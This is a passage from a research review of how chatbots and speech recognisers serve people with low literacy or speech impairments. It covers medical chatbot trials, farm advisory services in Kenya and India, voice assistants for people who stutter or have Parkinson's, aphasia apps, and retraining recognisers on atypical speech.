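| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot did alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

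### Where the information got lost

When participants described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when the models had the full text, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers, so understanding the reply was an even bigger problem than asking the question.

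The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The 34% figure is rough because it counts every condition a model mentioned, even those it played down.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations by hand, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

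The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave the right answer first but added wrong ones after the user provided more detail. In two others, the model focused on a minor detail such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each kind of mistake is.

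Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed, and this may explain the difference. Even without that detail, the other symptoms were alarming enough that GPT-4o should have asked a question before recommending rest.

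People who know the least about medicine may have the most to gain from a chatbot's knowledge, but they are also the least able to give it the relevant details. Someone who doesn't know that the sudden onset of a symptom matters, for example, has no reason to mention it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that standard tests start from a clear medical case. Doctors have to ask questions to turn a vague worry into a clear case, and a chatbot for the public has to do the same.

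Simulated patients don't reproduce the problem well. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, nearly twice the rate for real people. Its scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education and English fluency, but reported their tests of these variables in a supplement rather than the main article. Very few participants can have had low literacy, because everyone joined through an online research platform and had to read a detailed scenario in English. The scenario also described the symptoms for them. A real patient has to describe them unaided, but can answer questions about the pain when the scenario doesn't give the answer.

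The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best ones. Newer models may generate better questions or clearer answers. But the 2024 models could already identify most of the relevant conditions, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped these participants much.

### Chatbots that ask first

A later trial tested whether it helps for the chatbot to ask more questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the US to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. Participants described their own symptoms to it between June 2025 and April 2026. One version let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user, either with a doctor's standard questions (when it started, where it hurts, what makes it worse) or with questions the model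 chose for itself.

The researchers counted a result as accurate if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were 27.57% more accurate on average than the user-led one, and each was individually more accurate. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that chance could explain. Since the versions differed only in the instructions given to the model, the higher accuracy of the interviewing versions is good evidence that part of the failure with real users comes from a design choice.

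The trial measured whether the chatbot's list was right, but not whether people understood the list or acted on it sensibly, so it covers only half of the problem that Bean and colleagues found. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis. All the authors worked at Google, which tested its own system, and the user-led version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer new. Accuracy was also fairly high (72.6%) among 1,509 people from a general survey panel, but neither that group nor the main one is likely to include many people who struggle to read.

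An interview also takes effort. Someone who selects letters with a switch would need over half an hour to answer six open questions in ten words each. Yes-or-no questions would suit such users better.

Another approach is to teach people how to talk to the chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone consulted a health chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, and a random half were first offered videos of 30 seconds or less on how to start, steer and end a conversation. Raters then judged from the conversations how well participants understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 for those offered the videos and 2.34 for the rest.

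People aged 40 and over gained 0.76 points from the videos, twice the 0.38 gained by younger people. Rural participants gained less than urban ones (0.53 points compared with 0.73), although rural areas have fewer doctors. The researchers did not report results by literacy and could not check who had watched the videos.

The trial doesn't show that the chatbot improved anyone's health, since both groups used it and no group received ordinary care. The videos taught people how to conduct the conversations that the raters scored, which may have raised the scores without changing what people understood. Participants' own ratings of their understanding barely differed between the groups.

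Unusually, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) recruited only people without a university education for *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*. In their trial of 592 Australians, those who watched a short animation were less inclined to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems than those who saw still images (2.42 against 2.69 on a five-point scale). This may prevent some harm, but it does so by discouraging people from using the chatbot. The trial measured intentions, which may differ from what people do when they are ill.

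### Answers that are hard to understand

The losses in the second half of the Oxford conversations suggest that a correct answer is of little use if the reader can't pick out the important part. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that doctors found more complete and accurate tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The lay sample was very small. All ten were students or graduates, with an average age of about 25, so the problem would probably be worse for people who read with difficulty.

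Larger-scale evidence comes from farming. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, most of which farmers could use by voice. In a survey of more than 800 users, 33% said that the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so. About 30% of respondents had a university or similar qualification, a far higher share than among small farmers generally, so the 33% figure would probably be higher in a typical village.

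These farmers could often listen to the answers, so speech alone doesn't make advice easy to follow. A listener can't skim a long reply or glance back at the first step. Collis and colleagues therefore recommend that telephone services give short answers in a suitable style. This is sensible, but they did not compare short spoken answers with long ones.

### Interfaces for people who read little or nothing

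Research on low-literacy users began long before chatbots. In the 2000s, Indrani Medhi Thies and colleagues at Microsoft Research India designed interfaces that replaced written menus with drawings and recorded speech. In one comparison of ways to send money by phone, people with little or no literacy strongly preferred the designs without text. They completed more tasks when pictures and audio were combined, but they were faster and needed less help with a spoken dialogue.

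Whether speech was better than a keypad depended on how well the speech interface worked. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) cites a 2010 study of a phone forum for Indian farmers, who preferred pressing keys to using a poor speech recogniser. It also cites a 2009 study in which both literate and low-literacy users completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech interface than with a keypad.

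Many current services pass a question through several systems. In an example from Collis and colleagues, a Kenyan farmer phones to ask in Swahili when to plant beans. One system transcribes the question and another translates it into English. A language model looks up planting advice and the weather forecast, then writes a reply. The service translates the reply into Swahili and reads it aloud five to eight seconds after the question. The farmer doesn't have to read anything, but an error at any stage can spoil the advice.

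### Recognition errors in local languages

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) tested speech recognisers on recordings of people talking about farming. Google's service had a word error rate of 16.2% in Hindi and 70.7% in Odia, a language of eastern India. A Microsoft service that separates the voices of different speakers had a rate of 35.1% on the Odia recordings. Some of that difference may come from the change of service rather than the separation of voices, but across the tests, picking out the main speaker reduced errors by up to 66% in languages where recordings often contained several voices.

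*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026), by staff of the non-profit Digital Green and others, explains that the extra voices often belong to relatives or farm advisers helping the farmer use the app. Their help makes the service usable, but their speech can garble the transcript. Farmers get no warning when this happens, so they may receive a confident answer to a question they never asked. Transcripts that get the crop, pest or dose wrong are especially dangerous because they can lead to the wrong treatment. Google's Hindi service had a fairly low word error rate but ranked only seventh on a measure that gives farming terms more weight.

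Small errors can also add up over a conversation. FormBharo is a telephone agent that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme by asking one question at a time. More than half of the women in India's poorest fifth cannot read at all, so a written form excludes many of them. Dalmia and colleagues tested the agent on 960 simulated calls with 11 language models. With perfect transcripts, the models completed 93 to 100% of the form correctly. With transcripts from three real speech recognisers, that share typically fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, although accuracy on single answers typically fell by only 0.4 to 3.1 points. One reason is that a wrong answer early in the call can lead the agent to ask the wrong questions later.

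GLM-5.1 lost 41 points with the recogniser that worked best for most other models, but only 9 and 13 points with the other two recognisers. The recordings were the same, so the larger loss came from how the model and that recogniser worked together.

These figures may be optimistic for real calls. Five women aged 18 to 35 recorded the answers from a script, with only one difficulty at a time, such as background noise or a distant microphone. Real callers hesitate, correct themselves and give partial answers. FormBharo is now in a pilot in rural Maharashtra, but Dalmia and colleagues give no completion rates for real mothers.

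### Helpers and expert review

A chatbot can help people who don't read if somebody they know uses it for them. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) gave a WhatsApp chatbot to 20 community health workers in Rajasthan, India. These women get only a few weeks of initial training before they visit households to advise on pregnancy, vaccination and child health. The chatbot answered in Hindi from approved medical documents, and 15 nurse-midwives were available to answer questions it could not.

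The health workers sent 1,761 messages over 107 days. They sent 1,040 by tapping a question the chatbot had suggested, recorded 470 as audio and typed only 251. Some workers found Hindi spelling difficult and preferred to speak. Suggested questions also help people who don't know what to ask, though they can lead people towards questions the designers had already thought of.

The chatbot made some mistakes in transcribing voice messages. It transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a slow mother-in-law, because the Hindi words for breath (*saans*) and mother-in-law (*saas*) sound alike. It replied that there might be an error and answered the question about breathing. When the chatbot couldn't answer a spoken question, it showed the worker the transcript so that she could correct it. This safeguard is useful for people who can read, but the chatbot would have to read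 the transcript aloud to those who can't.

Expert review was much less successful. The chatbot passed 264 clinical questions to the nurse-midwives, who had to agree on an answer before it could reply. They agreed on only 19, and those replies took about 58 hours on average. By then most workers had found an answer elsewhere. The nurse-midwives were busy and worried about being held responsible for mistakes. A single qualified reviewer might have been faster, but someone would have had to pay them.

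Ramjee and colleagues call the health workers "low-literate", but 15 of the 18 they interviewed had completed at least twelfth grade. They interviewed only workers who had asked the chatbot at least ten questions, and a field worker phoned participants regularly to encourage them. Workers said the chatbot let them ask simple or embarrassing questions without being scolded, which is a plausible benefit. The study did not measure whether the workers gave mothers better advice.

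In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a study of a farm advice service in Ghana, 36 farmers strongly agreed that they trusted an AI-drafted diagnosis more when they knew a government farm adviser had checked it. A survey of people who used one service can't prove, as the paper says it does, that automated advice is less credible than checked advice, and greater trust doesn't make the advice more accurate. The farmers also asked for voice input and local languages such as Twi, so the service did not yet suit people who can't read.

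### Use and measured benefit

Much of the field evidence shows only that people use these services and like them. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) gave farmers a dashboard of readings from sensors in their fields for 15 days, then a WhatsApp chatbot that served the same purpose for another 15. The farmers had largely abandoned the dashboard by the second week but used the chatbot nearly every day. Conversation may well suit low-literacy users better, but the chatbot always came second, and 15 days is too short for the novelty to wear off. Satisfaction was also high in the survey that Collis and colleagues report, but half of those who had not followed the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies. Better speech recognition would not fix either problem.

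Many of the favourable results come from the organisations that run the services. Digital Green's own study, *Farmer.Chat* (2024), drew on more than 300 users and reported that its chatbot was easy to use, particularly for women and low-literacy farmers. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that another service, Virtual Agronomist, has increased profits by up to 4.7 times. That figure is the best case, and farmers who sign up for advice may differ from those who don't.

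An older method that needs no reading has stronger evidence behind it. Digital Green has long made farming videos in local languages, which advisers show to groups of farmers. According to Agrilinks' *Leaping Gender Gaps*, randomised trials found that the videos raised farmers' incomes by 24% and cut the cost of getting a farmer to adopt a new practice from $35 to $3.50. Chatbots can answer individual questions, which videos can't, but they have not yet been shown to bring benefits of this kind.

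Two trials now under way will measure farmers' productivity as well as their use of Digital Green's chatbot. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 Kenyan villages and runs until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027. A smaller Kenyan pilot, described in J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, provides AI advice to local agricultural entrepreneurs and the farmers they serve, and runs until January 2027.

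These trials could also reach people whom most studies miss. A survey of users leaves out anyone who has no phone, can't get past the first screen or gave up after two bad transcripts. An online survey can miss them even if it includes non-users. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* surveyed 574 Americans with an average age of 58, 93% of whom went online more than once a day. Compared with respondents who had adequate health literacy, those with poor health literacy had 2.36 times the odds of having used ChatGPT for medical information. But people with a high school education or less were less likely to have used it than graduates. Difficulty with health information may draw people to chatbots, while limited schooling may keep others away.

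The Kenyan and Ethiopian trials assign whole villages, so researchers can interview farmers who never open the chatbot and include them in the results. If they record who can read, they can see whether the least literate farmers benefit, or whether the average improves only because their better-educated neighbours benefit.

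## What users report, and changes to the interface

Users' accounts show what people do after an error, which an error rate doesn't measure. Mills, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perceptions of Voice-Assisted Technology as a Tool*, asked eight people with Parkinson's disease and seven carers in Northern Ireland about their smart speakers. One man had asked for Mozart and got a pop tune, so he shouted, then caught himself and repeated the request slowly. Another pauses in longer sentences, and the device starts answering before he has finished. A carer said her partner speaks too quietly for Alexa, tries again, gets frustrated and tells the carer to do it for him. The couple need Alexa at night because the switch for their landing lights is behind a heavy picture.

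*Attitudes Toward the Use of Voice-Assisted Technologies Among People With Parkinson Disease* (Duffy, Synnott and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 online survey of 290 people, 166 of whom used voice technology. Of these users, 45% said they often, usually or always had to repeat themselves, but 55% said the technology worked always or most of the time. Most respondents were confident with computers, and their voice problems were moderate on average.

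Speech therapists interviewed for *Exploring Speech and Language Therapists' Perspectives of Voice-Assisted Technology* said that voice-assisted devices often misunderstood clients whose speech the therapists could understand. Therapists are practised listeners, so a stranger might have understood less, but the speech still carried enough information to be understood.

Users usually respond by speaking louder, slower and more clearly, which is also what therapists ask of people with Parkinson's. Among the 108 users in the 2019 survey whose speech had changed, a quarter said the assistant now asked them to repeat themselves less than at first. They may have improved their speech, or just learned which commands work. Ten of them had lost confidence in their speech. In the Northern Irish groups, one carer doubted that the effort his wife made for Alexa carried over to talking to him.

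*Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed one Italian woman with Down syndrome for nine months. She made about 600 to 850 requests in a typical month, mostly to play music and control the device. The share of commands she retried fell from about 20% to below 10%. Her success rate also rose, so she had not simply stopped retrying. Shortening her commands would not have helped much, since about half of her two-word commands failed and length hardly predicted success overall.

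Some failures had little to do with her pronunciation. The device woke even when she called it "Alessa", but to check notifications she had to say the Italian word for "notification", which she didn't normally use. When she played loud music, the device sometimes missed her command to stop it. Designers could make the device accept more words for the same request, or lower the volume as soon as it detects speech.

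The device also helped her. She completed the task after 95% of 1,350 reminders and took her medicine after all 270 medication reminders. Her carer's reminders had worked about half the time, but that figure is an estimate from before the study. Reminders avoid the recognition problem because the device speaks first.

### People who stop, and people who never start

Before she had Alexa, the woman in Senette's study tried using a tablet to find music and information. She found the menus and icons too hard to use and went back to an MP3 player. We know this only because she later joined a study of something else.

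Surveys and reviews often miss the people for whom a device works worst. In the 2019 Parkinson's survey, 39 of the 205 people who owned voice technology had never used it. The questionnaire sent them straight to the final questions on privacy, so they skipped the ones about what had gone wrong. *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users* summarises an analysis of product reviews by disabled people who regularly used a voice assistant. About 86% of the comments were positive, but people whom the device never understood are unlikely to be regular users.

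The largest figure for abandonment comes from people without speech disorders. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) surveyed speakers from dialect communities in four parts of the United States. When recognition failed, 49.8% said they stopped using the technology and 21.9% said they asked someone else to operate it. "Stopping" may have meant giving up on one task, and many of these people could presumably type instead. The figure therefore can't be used as the rate at which users leave in the theoretical feedback loop, least of all for people with no alternative.

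Little other research is available. A review of voice assistants for people with dysarthria and similar conditions, *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, found only five eligible studies, one of which surveyed therapists. The participants in Northern Ireland were 55 to 77 years old, but they all had Parkinson's or cared for someone who did, so their complaints can't represent those of older people in general.

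### How often assistants cut off people who stutter

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Apple, provides the best link between users' complaints and a measured improvement. The team surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter, then tested changes to Apple's software on recordings from 91, including 53 of those surveyed. A speech therapist rated the stutter as mild in 12 of those surveyed, moderate in 31 and severe in 18.

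In a survey of people who stutter, 41% said voice assistants always or often cut them off. Most blamed pauses or blocks, moments when a speaker can't get the next sound out. Being cut off can also make the next attempt harder. One person said of a smart speaker, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

When Lea and colleagues asked people who stutter what kept them from using voice assistants more, 61% chose being cut off and 58% chose poor recognition. 37% didn't want others to hear them talking to a device, and 22% said that speaking took too much physical effort. Better software would not remove the last two reasons. How often people used assistants did not clearly vary with the severity of their stutter, so a company looking only at frequency of use could easily have missed the problem.

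For the recordings, participants spoke 121 commands in their own words, in a quiet place. The researchers chose new settings using 50 of the speakers and tested them on the other 41, all of whom had a moderate or severe stutter.

Apple's end-of-speech detection estimates how likely it is that the user has finished, and stops listening when the estimate passes a threshold. The standard threshold cuts off about 3% of utterances from the general population. It cut off 23.8% of the commands from the 41 test speakers, and more than half of the commands from seven of them. The researchers then tried three higher thresholds, each chosen to bring cut-offs down to 3% for people with a given severity of stutter:

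| Threshold chosen for | Commands cut off | Median delay after the user finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

If we treat the median delay as an average, the mild setting adds about 122 seconds of waiting over 100 commands and prevents about 19 cut-offs, or 6.5 seconds for each. That is probably worthwhile for somebody who would otherwise have to struggle through the whole command again. Going from mild to moderate adds about 22 seconds for each further cut-off prevented, and going from moderate to severe adds about 54.

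Typical speakers are cut off only about three times per 100 commands, so if the mild setting added the same delay for them, it would add at least 40 seconds of waiting for each cut-off it prevented. A single wait time for everybody serves one group badly, as in the invented timeout example. Letting each user choose avoids the conflict, provided they can find the setting.

### Removing words the speaker did not intend

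For the same 41 speakers, the word error rate was 25.4%. Added words made up 81% of the errors, often because the recogniser wrote the fragments of a repeated word as separate words. For example, it might write "be- be- become" as "be be become".

Lea and colleagues reduced the error rate to 12.4% by making the decoder rely more on likely wording and increasing its penalty for each added word. A separate program deleted "oh" when it was a filler, and repeated words that were unlikely to occur twice in a row. This program reduced the rate to 18.1% on its own and to 9.9% when combined with the decoder changes.

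Neither change required a new recogniser. Together, they lowered the error rate by 61% on recordings from the 41 speakers with more severe stutters, while general improvements to Apple's recognisers between 2017 and 2022 lowered it by about a third on recordings from all 91 speakers. Much of the original error rate therefore came from settings tuned for people who don't stutter.

Part of the improvement depends on what counts as correct. The reference transcripts contained the words annotators thought the speaker intended, so transcribing a repetition faithfully counted as an error. That suits the survey participants who complained about repetitions and fillers in their text messages. But the program could also shorten "I am so so happy", and a decoder that favours common commands may do worse on unusual names.

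After the changes, the assistant chose the wrong action 5.4% of the time, down from 10.4%. Even before them, it could often identify the command from a poor transcript. The standard threshold cut off nearly a quarter of commands, so for short commands, waiting longer before it stops listening may matter more than better transcription. Words added to the transcript cause more problems in dictation.

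All these tests used recordings, so it is unknown whether people speaking to the adjusted system would accept the delay or feel less rushed. The changes also suit stuttering particularly well. Lea and colleagues expect longer waits to help some people with Parkinson's or aphasia, but the changes do not address the distorted vowels of some kinds of dysarthria.

### What products offer

In 2022, Apple announced a setting that makes its assistant, Siri, wait longer before responding. By the time of Lea and colleagues' study, iPhone users could also type a request, or hold down a button while speaking to switch off end-of-speech detection. Amazon offered at least five wake words and Google two, but users could not create their own.

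Wake words worked only sometimes, rarely or never for 41% of the people who stutter. CANAXESS's *Accessible voice UX*, a 2026 guide from an Australian accessibility consultancy, recommends customisable wake words because some platforms still limit users to a small set.

In the Apple survey, all 27 people whose device supported hold-to-talk called it useful, and over half called it extremely useful. Some said they felt less rushed. No one measured how many errors it prevented. It also requires a hand that can hold a button, so the man at The Boston Home could not have used it, although a switch in his headrest might have worked instead.

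Newer assistants built on language models, such as Alexa+, are meant to keep track of a conversation, which would have helped Senette's participant. When she asked what was on television and then why a certain programme wasn't listed, Alexa often couldn't connect the two questions. Senette notes that there is still almost no evidence on how well the newer systems work for people with Down syndrome.

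### Correcting one word, switching and confirming

When a system gets one word wrong, it often makes the user say the whole sentence again. Simple arithmetic shows how costly this is. If a sentence has $n$ words and each has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the average number of words the user must speak to get a perfect transcript is

$$\frac{n}{(1-p)^n}\ \text{when repeating everything,}\qquad \frac{n}{1-p}\ \text{when repeating only the wrong words.}$$

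For ten words and a 10% error rate, the first user needs about 29 words and the second about 11. At a 30% error rate, the first needs about 354 and the second about 14, so in practice the first user gives up.

Real errors are not independent. A recogniser that writes "always" for "olives" may do so every time, in which case repeating one word helps no more than repeating ten. CANAXESS therefore recommends letting users switch to touch or typing for the difficult word without losing the rest. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a consultancy's guide rather than a trial.

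*Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* tested correction and confirmation with eight people with aphasia, over two one-hour video calls. (AAC, or augmentative and alternative communication, refers to aids that supplement or replace speech.) One prototype highlighted doubtful words in a sentence and offered three replacements for each. It worked well when the right word was among them, but when a man wrote "Balti" for Baltimore, it offered Lahore, Gilgit and Karachi.

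Another prototype turned the user's speech into a picture for the user to confirm. One woman said "Sunday" and saw an ice-cream sundae, so she could catch the mistake before anyone else heard it. She found the extra steps tiring but necessary. People who read with difficulty can also check a picture more easily than a transcript.

Other participants thought confirmation would be too slow for a family conversation, where nobody waits. The researchers operated the prototypes themselves and did not compare them with a version without a confirmation step. The sessions therefore show that pictures can reveal some errors, but not how many they prevent or whether people would use them every day. Confirmation makes more sense before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message, than before switching on a light.

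### Apps that rewrite aphasic speech

Several teams now use language models to turn broken speech into complete sentences. *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an app for people with mild to moderate aphasia. A recogniser transcribes what the user says, and a language model combines those words with the other person's question to write a sentence. The user checks the sentence before the phone says it aloud. Three stroke survivors and a carer helped choose the features.

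Four people with aphasia used a web version in September 2024 to answer eight preset questions about booking a holiday. They rated its usability at 75 out of 100 on average, above the 70 that the researchers treat as acceptable. Because only four people took part, the average for similar users could plausibly be from about 60 to 90. Participants had help during the test, and the researchers did not measure how often the sentences matched what the speaker meant.

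Participants liked the simple screen but wanted faster and more accurate answers. The researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes misinterpreted people or wrote too much. In a separate group of six clinicians, one worried about giving people false hope. Another pointed out that users must be able to judge whether a sentence is right, which is difficult for someone whose aphasia also affects reading or understanding.

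A user may also accept a sentence that is wrong. One man in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* said that he gives up after several failed attempts to explain himself, or agrees with the other person even if it isn't what he meant. He might do the same with an app. Another participant said "I go to London for to eat". The software transcribed "for to eat" as "for Eid" and then wrote that he had enjoyed the Eid celebrations there. A listener would have understood him better from his original sentence.

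A language model cannot detect some mistakes from the words alone. A woman in the same study had once said Monday when she meant Wednesday. Both days make sense, so the model would have no basis for correcting the word, and by smoothing out her hesitation it could remove the only sign of the error. More training data would not solve this, but checking a calendar or asking her to confirm the day might.

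Tests on stored transcripts are larger but can't establish what the speaker meant. Al-Tamimi and colleagues gave eight models 30 exchanges from AphasiaBank, and five team members chose the best answers. They chose Mixtral's answer for 11 of the 30 and then used that model in the prototype. The team used the chosen answers as the reference for what the speakers had intended, although no one could ask the speakers. If all eight answers to an exchange were wrong, the one the team found most convincing still became the reference.

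*Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* (Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4o could restore the intended sentence, using 1,982 utterances from 180 AphasiaBank speakers. Annotators had already marked the wrong words, but an app would have to find them itself. One score measured how close two sentences were in meaning, and such a score can stay high even when the reconstructed sentence gives the wrong day for a meeting. The paper also cites an earlier study of people retelling Cinderella, in which a model's five best guesses included the intended word 66.8% of the time. Even with a familiar story, a list of five suggestions would often lack the right word, so users need an easy way to reject them all.

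An AI-written message may be correct but not sound like the user. *I, Robot?* (2025) cites consultations in which people raised concerns about privacy and whether AI-written messages are authentically the user's own. Its lead author, who has a speech impairment, spent three months using an aid trained on seven months of his own communication. Participants in the aphasia study preferred summaries with personal details to generic ones.

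*It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on evaluating such aids, recommends asking users how well the text matches their intent, and including names and other hard-to-predict words in the tests. For people with aphasia, researchers could add a check that doesn't depend on reading. They could show the speaker a picture of a particular sandwich, have them order it through the app, and see what a stranger brings. Researchers could then count the wrong sentences that users had accepted, which a satisfaction score misses.

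## Retraining shared recognisers on atypical speech

A longer wait or a confirmation step limits the damage from recognition errors without changing the recogniser. Developers can also retrain the recogniser on atypical speech. If they retrain a shared model that everybody uses, new users benefit without recording anything. That matters most to people who can't easily read out hundreds of phrases.

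### A small addition to a large training set

Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, tried this with Google's Universal Speech Model, which recognises more than 100 languages. They repeated its last stage of training, which uses recordings with transcripts, adding 1,158 hours from 1,246 Project Euphonia speakers to about 100,000 hours of other speech. The added speech made up about 1% of the total. They then tested the model on 199 new speakers reading new phrases.

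Errors on these phrases fell by 33%. They also fell by 26% on spontaneous conversation from 29 people, although all the added training speech was read from prompts. The team varied how heavily the training drew on the new recordings, with these word error rates:

| Weight of the added speech | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Typical US English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% |
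| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 13.6% |

(The last column comes from different and harder material, so only the changes within it matter.)

If the original weights add up to one, a weight of 0.1 means about 9% of the training examples came from the added speech, and a weight of 10 means about 91%. At 91%, the model trained mostly on repeats of the same 1,158 hours. Results for typical speakers barely worsened, but mildly affected speakers got worse results than with no added speech, probably because the model had fitted too closely to the phrases and voices in the collection.

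A large recogniser can respond to a slurred consonant in one way and a crisp one in another, so people with typical and atypical speech don't have to compete as they did over the single wait in the invented timeout example. Nobody labelled the added recordings as atypical, so the model must have learned the difference from the sound. However, the benchmarks average over many typical speakers, which could hide a small loss for some of them, such as people with an uncommon accent.

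*AS-ASR*, a study of aphasic speech, did find a trade-off, but its design made one likely. The team fine-tuned the smallest version of Whisper on a fixed total of 11,200 segments and varied the share from people with aphasia. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, errors on aphasic speech fell and errors on typical speech rose. But because the total was fixed, typical speech dropped from 10,080 segments to 1,120. Tobin and colleagues added atypical speech without removing anything, and they used a model about 50 times larger.

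Google's model improved by about the same proportion at every severity, 32 to 35%, so people who started with many errors still had many. At the best setting, the model got nearly one word in three wrong for severely affected speakers. The test also left out the most severe category, which the researchers call "profound".

Using a bigger model with broader training reduced errors nearly as much as adding the new recordings, and doing both reduced them further. On part of the test, a much smaller Google recogniser had an error rate of 38.2%, which fell to 26.4% after training on the Euphonia speech. The large model's error rate was 28.8% without that speech and 17.5% with it. That reduction closed 64% of the gap between the unmodified large model and small models tuned to each speaker.

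### The 2025 competition

Google can't share the Euphonia recordings, so outsiders can't repeat this experiment. The Speech Accessibility Project's corpus made an open contest possible. Zheng and colleagues report that 22 teams entered the project's 2025 competition, with about 290 hours of training speech from 369 people. The organisers ranked the teams on speech from 50 other people, using only sentences that did not appear in the training set.

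The best entry had a word error rate of 8.11%, against 17.82% for an unmodified Whisper model, large-v2. The organisers had tried eight unmodified models and chose large-v2 as the baseline because it was the most accurate. (The newer large-v3 had an error rate of 22.81%.) Ten of the 22 teams still failed to beat large-v2, so having suitable recordings did not guarantee an improvement.

The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, used what its leader called "a simple approach" (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025). They fine-tuned Parakeet, an openly available recogniser from Nvidia, and cut long recordings into sentences. The second-placed team cut them into 15-second pieces. Cutting matters because some recognisers work badly on long recordings, which slow speakers often produce. Whisper, for instance, tends to output repeated or made-up text when a recording is longer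 than its 30-second window.

The winners also averaged several saved versions of their model:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in version $k$, and $K$ is the number of versions. Each version has some quirks caused by the order of its training examples, and averaging tends to cancel them. The averaged version is a single model, so it runs no slower than any one of the originals.

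The third-placed team tried to reduce invented text. It prepared the audio with WhisperX, a set of tools built around Whisper, and cleaned up the transcripts with fixed rules. The fourth-placed team used a language model to correct the transcripts, which risks replacing an obvious mistake with a plausible one. Every team changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the contest how much each step contributed. Some of the gain may also come from training on the project's style of transcription, which unmodified Whisper didn't have.

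Recognition improved more for people with ALS than for people with Parkinson's, even though people with Parkinson's supplied nearly three-quarters of the training speech. Averaged over the top five teams, the error rate fell from 16.9% to 7.4% for ALS and from 17.1% to 10.1% for Parkinson's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have been more alike. With the winning model, error rates for individual Parkinson's speakers had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 for ALS, so some people with Parkinson's must have had error rates far above their group's average of 9.6%. The test included too few speakers with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke for the organisers to report on them.

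### Training on Parkinson's speech alone

In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how far training on one condition carries over. They fine-tuned the medium-sized Whisper only on speech from people with Parkinson's in the project's first release. The word error rate for new speakers with Parkinson's was 10.7% overall, 7.9% for commands to a digital assistant, 19.3% for spontaneous speech and 30.5% for the most severe group.

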